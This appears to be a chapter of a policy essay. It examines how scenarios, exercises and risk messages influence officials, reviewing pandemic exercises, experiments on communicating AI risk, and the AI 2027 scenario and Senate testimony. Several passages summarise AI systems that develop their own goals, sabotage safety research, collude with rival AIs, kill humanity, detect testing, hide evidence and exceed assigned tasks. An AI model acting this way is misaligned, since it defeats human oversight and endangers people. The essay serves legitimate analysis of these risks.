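The Inquiry recommended that the government replace single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios, plan to prevent emergencies as well as handle their consequences, and examine how one emergency could set off another. It also called for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years.

The government has moved faster on pandemics than on the general method. It made its pandemic scenarios more generic in 2022, and in March 2026 it replaced its 2011 influenza strategy with one that covers five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes. The UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) commits all four UK governments to prepare for diverse scenarios across these routes. The worst-case pandemic in the 2025 register was still respiratory, with 840,000 deaths if nobody intervened.

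The risk register still has one reasonable worst case for each risk. In July 2025, the UK Government (2025) promised to review this method and to work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that would consider more scenarios. A year later, the Cabinet Office reported that the review was considering multiple scenarios and that changes would follow from 2027. It had also set up a red team to challenge its own assessment of 23 emergency capabilities.

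In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, with thousands of participants. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) says it took place over three days in September and October and featured a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The organisers deliberately chose a scenario unlike previous pandemics, which reduced the danger of planning only for another Covid-19. But because they used only one disease, they could not test how plans would cope with several kinds of outbreak. The government expects to publish the full findings in winter 2026.

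### Gaps that a probability cannot show

Despite the failures of single scenarios, organisers can use an unlikely or exaggerated one to find a real weakness, provided that nobody treats its death toll as a forecast. Cheney could not have learned from a probability of 3% or 14% that the country had one dose of smallpox vaccine for every 23 people, or which agency would give the injections. Dark Winter's players ran into both problems within hours. The country was short of vaccine whether each patient infected three people or ten, although the infection rate affected how many doses it needed.

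Different scenarios also expose different weaknesses. In February 2016, British health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS in Exercise Alice. Participants identified a need for better plans for quarantine and for tracking patients' contacts, which planning around the influenza scenario had neglected. The government did not include these findings in its main pandemic plan or budget enough to act on them, and when Covid-19 arrived four years later, it had not built a system on the scale required.

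Planners who use several scenarios should estimate probabilities separately, because Tetlock's experts gave less coherent estimates after imagining many outcomes. An exercise can produce a valuable list of shortages even if participants leave with badly inflated estimates of the danger, since officials can check a vaccine shortage by counting doses. They have no comparable way to check a feeling that an attack is likely.

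### Controlled evidence and exercises about AI

Few researchers have tested exercises or multiple scenarios with control conditions and real planners. One of the closest studies is a set of field experiments by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) with experts on long-term investment in American freight transport. The experts judged an investment more favourably if it did well in the scenario they had just considered, and less favourably if it did badly. Using several scenarios did not change their confidence on average, but afterwards they tended to prefer flexible investments. Findings from transport planners judging projects may not hold for ministers planning for catastrophes. But they fit the British experience with influenza, since one scenario appears to shift people towards whatever would help in that scenario.

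Other researchers use wargames as experiments. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, for example, gave teams in the same nuclear crisis different cyber capabilities and weaknesses. This shows how the details of a scenario affect players' choices during a game, but testing whether playing improves their judgment afterwards would require comparing them with similar people who did not play.

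Exercises about AI have mostly produced practical lessons and organisers' observations. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a four-hour tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. After a second exercise that September, it published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. The agency might have written something similar without the exercises.

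Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game for current and future decision-makers, deals with more advanced AI. Players lead governments and companies that compete to develop it. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games over four years and reported that races between players were destabilising and cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These patterns may reflect how people behave under competition, but they also depend on the game's rules. Designers of an AI exercise must decide how quickly the systems improve and how easily players can control them. Those choices can determine the outcome, as the assumption of ten infections per patient did in Dark Winter, and most officials would know too little about AI to challenge them.

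## Messages about AI risk tested on the public

Researchers have tested warnings about AI mostly on the public, usually paid volunteers who read something online and answer questions straight afterwards. The results may not hold for officials, but most of the experiments are about AI risk, and several had more participants than the childcare trial, which analysed 623 legislators.

### One victim or a statistic

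*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, by Tabi Ward and colleagues, describes an experiment that Ward led as an honours thesis. The team wrote short stories about several dangers, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

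Concern rose whichever version people read, and ended up 0.06 points higher among those who read about a single victim. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so it is probably real, but it is tiny. On a five-point scale, for example, it would be 1.5% of the range between the lowest and highest answers.

The team concluded that vividness explained the gap. Participants rated the single-victim stories as more vivid (one caption in the online account reverses this), and after the researchers controlled for those ratings, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. But the researchers did not vary vividness separately, so participants may have rated a story as more vivid because it worried them.

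The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, was the only hypothetical one. The others came from news reports. This suggests that a scenario can worry people without any record of the harm, and that their worry may not depend much on how strong the evidence is. It does not show that invented stories work better than true ones, because a nerve agent is also deadlier than a deepfake.

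### Whether vivid stories persuade in general

In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross proposed that vivid, concrete information influences people more than dull abstractions do, partly because people pay more attention to it and remember it better. Two years later Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little evidence that vivid information is more persuasive. The evidence that people remember it better is somewhat stronger.

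Kisielius and Sternthal (1984) argued in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* that the results are inconsistent because vividness makes a message more persuasive when the information it brings to mind is favourable, and less persuasive when that information is unfavourable. A detailed story about an AI system seizing power might remind one official of a real security failure and another of a science-fiction film.

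The evidence for stories is better than the evidence for vividness alone, but its strength depends on what the stories are compared with. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, combined dozens of experiments and found that stories moved people towards the views expressed in them. The correlation was 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes. With two groups of equal size, these correspond to differences of a little over a third of a standard deviation. But many such experiments compare a story with no message, so they do not show that stories persuade better than statistics. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found that stories had an advantage overall but that the evidence was mixed when the alternative was statistics.

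Ward's experiment also relied on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to help one known person more readily than a large number of anonymous people. Recent tests have found little support for this effect. A 2016 analysis of 41 results found an average correlation of only 0.05. When Maier and colleagues later reanalysed those results to correct for journals' likely preference for positive findings, the correlation fell to 0.002. They also repeated a well-known 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, and FORRT's database of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. When another team repeated a 2005 experiment, the 1,835 Americans in the new study were no more willing to give money to one named and pictured child than to a group of unidentified children.

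Those studies mostly measured willingness to help, and a person can become more worried about a danger without wanting to donate. Still, they are a reason to treat a 0.06-point gap cautiously until someone repeats the AI experiment.

Stories may at least keep whatever advantage they have over other kinds of message. *Long-Term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 studies that measured people's views both immediately and after a delay. Winett and colleagues cited it as evidence that the effects of stories fade little in two weeks. However, it only compared stories with other kinds of message, so the effect of the stories could have faded even if their advantage lasted. If a story raised support by ten points and a factual report by six, and both then lost four, the story would still be four points ahead.

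### Extinction against jobs and children

The subject of a warning may matter more than whether it is told as a story. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling.

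Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked worst or second-worst with most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. Vivid storytelling did not help much, and on jobs and children, emotional stories did worse than messages that simply stated a risk. This is hard to reconcile with Ward's advice to make AI risks vivid.

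A forced choice shows only how the 18 messages rank, so even the lowest-ranked message could still make people more likely to sign a petition. People were also judging for themselves what would move them, and such judgments can be unreliable, as they were for the legislators who said they valued economic evidence. Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single message can shift a topic's average. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real.

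Two of the researchers, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk. A third, Jai Bhambra, works for the campaign agency Blue State. In a survey four months before the test, the foundation had picked out jobs and relationships as promising themes, so the test supported a strategy it favoured. But the team takes extinction seriously and had no obvious wish to see that theme fail.

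They plan to win support for safety tests, independent audits and liability rules by talking about harms that people already worry about, hoping the same rules will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Even if the plan worked, a story about a child could persuade a legislator to vote for safety testing without giving them a better idea of how likely extinction is. The vote might be right, but the legislator's support would be less likely to last if chatbots became safer for children.

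### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Critics of extinction warnings worry that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

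The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, people who saw them rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. With or without the headlines, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

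The capability question asked how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. A respondent could therefore give a higher answer after learning that a catastrophe was possible, even without thinking it would happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

The results are also weak evidence about whether one AI risk would crowd out another in a legislature. A participant can rate two dangers as serious, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. A hearing on extinction could displace one on biased hiring software even if every member remained just as worried about the software.

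In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans to read extracts from three published articles about the dangers of AI, including one that compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, people viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control. The researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change. They also compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so some of the changes they found could come from taking a survey twice.

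The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI. Some explanations described the systems in human terms, such as how they "think", while others described the same facts in mechanical terms. The wording made little difference to people's views. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text affects readers more than its style, at least in a single session.

### An hour at Harvard

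A survey of people who heard in person an argument that AI poses an extinction risk found far larger changes. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

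Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely without outside interference. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. Respondents chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers recorded the midpoint of each. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, so it can rise by 20 points when only a few people near the middle move up one band.

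The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have answered differently because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped to persuade them. Soares also co-wrote the paper. The audience had chosen to attend, and only about half of the 180 people there answered both surveys. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

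The results also don't show that the audience's estimates became more accurate. In 2023, the median AI researcher gave 5% on a similar question that didn't include the assumption about outside interference. The audience started far above 5% and moved higher, which made their estimates less accurate if the researchers were roughly right and more accurate if Soares was right.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But a good speaker can make people more confident without making them better informed, and the officials in Friedman's surveys were already far too confident.

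The event affected newcomers most. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, and by three points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts in general were unpersuaded, but a minister who has never heard the argument would plausibly change their estimate more than an adviser who hears it every week.

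### Making a distant risk feel close

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI program that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future, rather than just read a story about it. The program asks participants about their circumstances, writes an opening, works out how events might affect them and suggests phrases as they continue the story. Neither of the team's two experiments was about AI risk. In one, participants imagined waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day.

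The researchers compared these participants with people who read a professionally written story on the same topic and with people who used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the main group scored.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
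| Feels close to own life, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feels close to own life, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

Both topics came to feel closer by about the same amount, but support rose much more for satellite security than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected the larger rise because satellite security is less partisan. They also changed the questions between the experiments, from two items about science funding to seven more detailed ones about satellites, so the topic may not fully explain the difference. In the science experiment, support rose among people who knew little about the issue but hardly rose among the rest.

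The feeling that an event is close is not evidence that it is likely. The researchers also show how to set up the program for a world in which gravity stops working, and a participant could presumably write a moving account of that too. An official who spent six minutes writing about life after an AI catastrophe might find the danger much easier to take seriously without learning anything about its probability.

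Emotion does not always lead to support. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter from 2050. The letters came from either an imagined stranger or a future version of the parent's own child. Every text described one good future and one bad one.

The letters made parents feel more empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or on whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. A letter from the parent's own child worked no better than one from a stranger. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, although Powdthavee and colleagues treat that result as exploratory. If an AI scenario also made success seem less likely to an official, it could weaken the case for acting.

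The analysis included only parents who had opened both futures. That left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the two letter groups, so more parents may have abandoned the letters. Those who finished the letters were probably more interested, which should have made an effect on support easier to find.

### What local officials believed

None of these experiments involved officials, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a major public issue.

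The share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. The share expecting a positive effect fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% a year later, while the share expecting a negative effect rose from 35% to 55%.

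These large changes happened without anyone assigning officials a message to read. A widely used product may have influenced officials more than a written warning could, because they could try it themselves. But officials also saw a year of news coverage and public argument about AI, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other events.

Officials mostly expected ordinary political and social harms from AI. Across the two surveys, 83% expected it to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, and 69% expected more misinformation. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how it would affect international conflict or the chance of a war between great powers. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their job, and 52% did not. Newcomers like these changed their views most in the Harvard and science-funding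 studies, although by late 2026 many officials have heard far more about AI than they had in 2023.

Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI's effects but disagreed more about policy. A presentation that brought their beliefs closer might therefore do little to narrow the gap in their votes.

No published experiment appears to have given some officials a scenario about AI and others a bare probability, and then compared their beliefs or decisions. The nearest is *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, a trial in which state legislators received emails containing either stories or expert information about AI. Schiff and Schiff found that emails about AI's ethical implications drew as much interest as emails about economic competition, regardless of party, and that legislatures with more staff and resources responded more. The trial measured attention but not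 belief. Advice on whether officials respond better to AI scenarios or to probabilities is therefore extrapolated from studies of the public, or of officials who were judging hostage rescues, childcare and zoning rules.

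## The AI 2027 scenario

Outside experiments, at least one detailed AI scenario has reached the top of a government. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a story with dated events about how an American company could automate AI research and lose control of the result. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a researcher with a strong forecasting record. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

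*AI 2027*'s effect on officials is harder to measure than the childcare story's, because nobody randomly assigned officials to read it. The evidence is mainly a few public remarks, a Senate hearing and the authors' own accounts.

### From automated coding to two endings

In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster with its model Agent-1 than they would without AI help. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals it a month later. In March, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The company runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

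All this labour only quadruples the pace of progress, because coding is only one part of research. Research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running, so OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to do that too. Each generation then helps build a better one, and by December 2027 the company has superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Lifland described the rest of the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). OpenBrain's systems develop their own goals, and staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research. The company keeps going until somebody leaks the warnings to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives then votes on whether to continue or slow down, knowing that China is only a few months behind.

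If the committee votes to continue, the AI gives its successors its own goals, and the government and army come to depend on them. Robots build factories that build more robots. American and Chinese systems negotiate an apparent peace deal that serves only their own interests, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and keeps control, although it has only a few months to check its work. Lifland said the team tried to write a good ending that relied less on luck, but could not make one seem realistic.

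### The forecasts beneath the story

AI 2027 came with separate forecasts of computing power, security, the goals AI systems might have, when a superhuman coder would arrive, and how fast progress would be afterwards. The forecast of the coder's arrival relied heavily on "time horizons". An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research organisation METR had found that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take a person years, with 80% reliability.

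These models mostly did not produce the dates in the story. When the team began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo already thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the team did not work out its forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive and how fast it would progress afterward until relatively late. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, so those forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning.

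### Why the authors wrote a story

Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought that most claims about the future of AI were too vague to check or argue with. Many people said that AI might take over, but few worked through how it would happen. A concrete story lets a critic point to the step that seems wrong, and lets everyone see later who was right. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in 2021, which got many things wrong but correctly predicted $100 million training runs and American restrictions on chip exports.

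Writing the story also forced the team to notice questions they would otherwise have missed. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Lifland said they also wanted to reach a wide audience, and that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument. The studies of vividness only weakly support this claim about persuasion.

Lifland gave another reason why even a careful scenario contains strange events. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A realistic scenario therefore needs some surprises, but each one will probably turn out wrong.

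*AI 2027* is a scenario with probabilities attached. Forecasts appear in a panel beside the text, and the story has two endings, partly to keep readers from thinking it too confident. The story is much easier to remember than the forecasts.

### Readers in government

The most important known reader is Vice President JD Vance. On May 15, 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Douthat's interview with Vance followed six days later and is summarised in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

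This shows that Vance had read *AI 2027*, or at least said he had, but not that it persuaded him. In February 2025 he had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". His answer to Douthat was more open, but fear of falling behind China was already common in Washington, and someone who had never read the scenario could have given the same answer. The story may even have strengthened that fear, since OpenBrain's leaders cite China's progress as a reason to keep going.

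There is even less evidence that *AI 2027* changed a policy. Convincing evidence would be something like a memo that cites it, or an official who describes changing course because of it. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (June 2026) found it unclear how Vance's thinking on AI might translate into policy. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which he called "morally binding". The commitments were voluntary, and that summer's security incidents are a more likely cause than *AI 2027*, which was published 17 months earlier.

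Evidence about legislators is also thin. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a June 2025 House hearing at which a witness warned that any country that developed superintelligence could lose control of it. That is the central danger in *AI 2027*, but people had been warning Congress about it for years. A subcommittee invited Kokotajlo to testify in 2026, but it may have done so because he had worked at OpenAI, not because he had written a scenario. He did not mention the scenario in his spoken statement.

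### False precision

Critics object that the scenario gives specific months and numbers of AI copies for events nobody can predict so exactly. The authors agreed that many of the details were improbable, as they are in any long scenario. Lifland put the chance that AI would develop the particular goals they described at perhaps 10% or 20%.

"AI 2027" states that its forecasts beyond 2026 are much less reliable. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The notes say this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years, but readers who skip them see only the one-year figure.

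AI 2027 defends its detail mainly on the grounds that vague predictions cannot be wrong and so teach nobody anything. This is a good reason for forecasters to write detailed scenarios, but it applies less to a minister who reads one once and never returns to check it.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The most technical criticism came in June 2025 from a writer who uses the name titotal. One version of the team's model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, then infinitely many doublings take only

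T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T.

If the first doubling took four months, AI would be able to complete tasks of any length within 40 months. The starting point makes little difference. A system with a time horizon of one hour would need 11 doublings to reach about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, which would take 27 months. A system that started at one minute would take only six months longer. If doubling times stayed at four months, the gap would be about two years.

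The team had two reasons to expect some acceleration. An AI system that can do everything a person can has no limit on the length of the tasks it can complete, so its time horizon must become infinite at some point. Going from a one-month task to a two-month task may also require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. But it doesn't follow from either reason that each doubling should take 10% less time, and a slightly different figure can move the result by years.

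Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of titotal's objections, and that another reader, Peter Johnson, had found problems earlier. Corrections in July 2025 pushed back the model's median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. Lifland rejected titotal's broader argument that this kind of forecasting has little value. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

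Before AI 2027 was published, forecasters from the company FutureSearch studied its authors' models and concluded that a superhuman coder would take longer to develop than the authors expected, because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention.

The flaws in the model do not refute the scenario, because its main date came from Kokotajlo's judgment. That offers little reassurance to readers who trusted the date because it seemed to be based on mathematics.

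In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, acknowledged that disagreement about acceleration was a major weakness. It added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for automated coding, but the same people chose the inputs for each, and they admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

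### One path mistaken for the forecast

In AI 2027, the year 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year, but many readers took it as the authors' prediction. The authors' medians, the dates by which they gave an even chance, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

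Lifland said the title added to the confusion, and that more people fixed on the date than the team had expected. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining the difference. Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with new medians, which exaggerated the change in the authors' views.

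The ending is just as easy to misread. Lifland thought an AI system with the wrong goals was less than 50% likely to kill all humans, even after it had taken over, and many of his co-authors put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the story. An official who remembers only that everyone dies in 2030 would miss this uncertainty, and would not know that the writers did not feel strongly about the date.

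### Revised dates and graded predictions

The authors moved their median forecasts for human-level AI later, then partly reversed the change. The table uses their definition of it, an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
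| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the return to earlier dates to faster-than-expected progress in coding agents. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the team moved its forecasts slightly earlier again, although they were now conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

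AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The August update put the figure at 70–90%.

| Prediction in the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
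| A company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leading American company is 3–9 months ahead | The lead was 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |
| The best Chinese models are six months behind | They were about seven months behind |

These grades call for caution because the authors graded their own predictions, and the overall pace depends on how they average very different measures. The 65% comes from averaging categories, but a simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%. The original graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace predicted by that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model.

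Even so, the record is good for a detailed forecast in a fast-moving field, especially on coding and revenue. It supports the first part of the scenario much more than the ending. Revenue in 2025 is almost no evidence of whether a superintelligent system would attack people. The authors also warned that their forecasts became much weaker after 2026.

Nobody has measured how the revisions affected officials' trust in the scenario. News coverage made them look like a retreat, with headlines such as the Guardian's "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". But forecasters should change their estimates when evidence arrives, and by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median was only about a year later than at publication, and still far earlier than his 2018 median of around 2070. The title is the bigger problem, because officials who learned the date "2027" will probably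 conclude that the forecast was wrong if that year passes quietly. They would have little reason to think so if they had learned that the scenario could happen within a few years but might take much longer.

### Kokotajlo's testimony to the Senate

On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate homeland security subcommittee. His five-minute statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, was far shorter than *AI 2027* and had no characters, fictional company or ending. He kept the story's central mechanism and added a recent incident and a number.

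He told the senators that today's problems could grow because OpenAI and Anthropic plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. People now act like managers of AI employees, he said, but would become more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, dependent on the systems' own explanations to understand what was happening. Supervision would also get harder because AI systems increasingly notice when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less readable, and they are getting better at hacking and so at hiding evidence.

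He then used the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI systems already pursue goals nobody gave them. He said the agents had reasonable-looking scores on safety evaluations and knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks. The incident made the first steps of his argument easier to check, but it did not establish later ones, such as the claim that companies would lose control of groups of agents hundreds of times larger.

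The number was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Other people in the industry had similar expectations. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July 2026 letter claiming, among other things, that full automation was close. However, a company's target is not a forecast, and employees who sign such a letter are probably more worried than their colleagues.

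Kokotajlo's 50% was the probability that research would be automated, and his statement gave no probability of catastrophe. A senator who wanted one would have to estimate the chance of disaster if research were automated. If that estimate were 10%, the chance of disaster by this route would be 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. If it were 60%, the chance would be 30%. Listeners could easily apply the 50% to the wrong event, but the figure has one advantage over a probability of extinction, because people will be able to check by 2029 whether the event happened.

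He also recommended policies to the senators. He asked for much more transparency about AI companies, complaining that METR could investigate only one of several incidents and had only six days on OpenAI's premises. He also wanted the government to redirect computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic use around half of their computing power for research and development, and he suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. *AI 2027* had contained no such recommendations. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the same team's scenario of what governments should do, did not appear until July 2026.

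### How the senators responded

The senators were most interested in the attack and in who should pay for such damage. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said he was unsure whether AI would drive humanity extinct but was deeply concerned about attacks by AI agents. Hawley wanted to make companies liable for reckless design. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he had announced his bill the day before, so the testimony cannot have prompted it.

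In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's account of AI systems building their successors started a debate about whether stricter safeguards would let China overtake the United States. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about a competitive disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked.

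Other senators took up parts of the evidence that matched their existing interests. Ashley Moody, a Republican, asked about transparency and incident reporting, a topic close to Kokotajlo's first request, but also raised fraud and harm to children. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had already co-sponsored with Hawley to test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough.

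Four other witnesses testified at the hearing, and several also discussed the attack, so nobody can isolate the effect of Kokotajlo's five minutes of testimony. The hearing also doesn't show whether any senator's estimate of the danger changed. The senators most readily supported liability, which punishes a company after harm has occurred and may deter carelessness. Kokotajlo wanted to slow automated research before it became dangerous, which would require senators to overcome their fear of China. He argued that slowing American companies could slow China too. In *AI 2027*, at least, China stays close by stealing OpenBrain's work.

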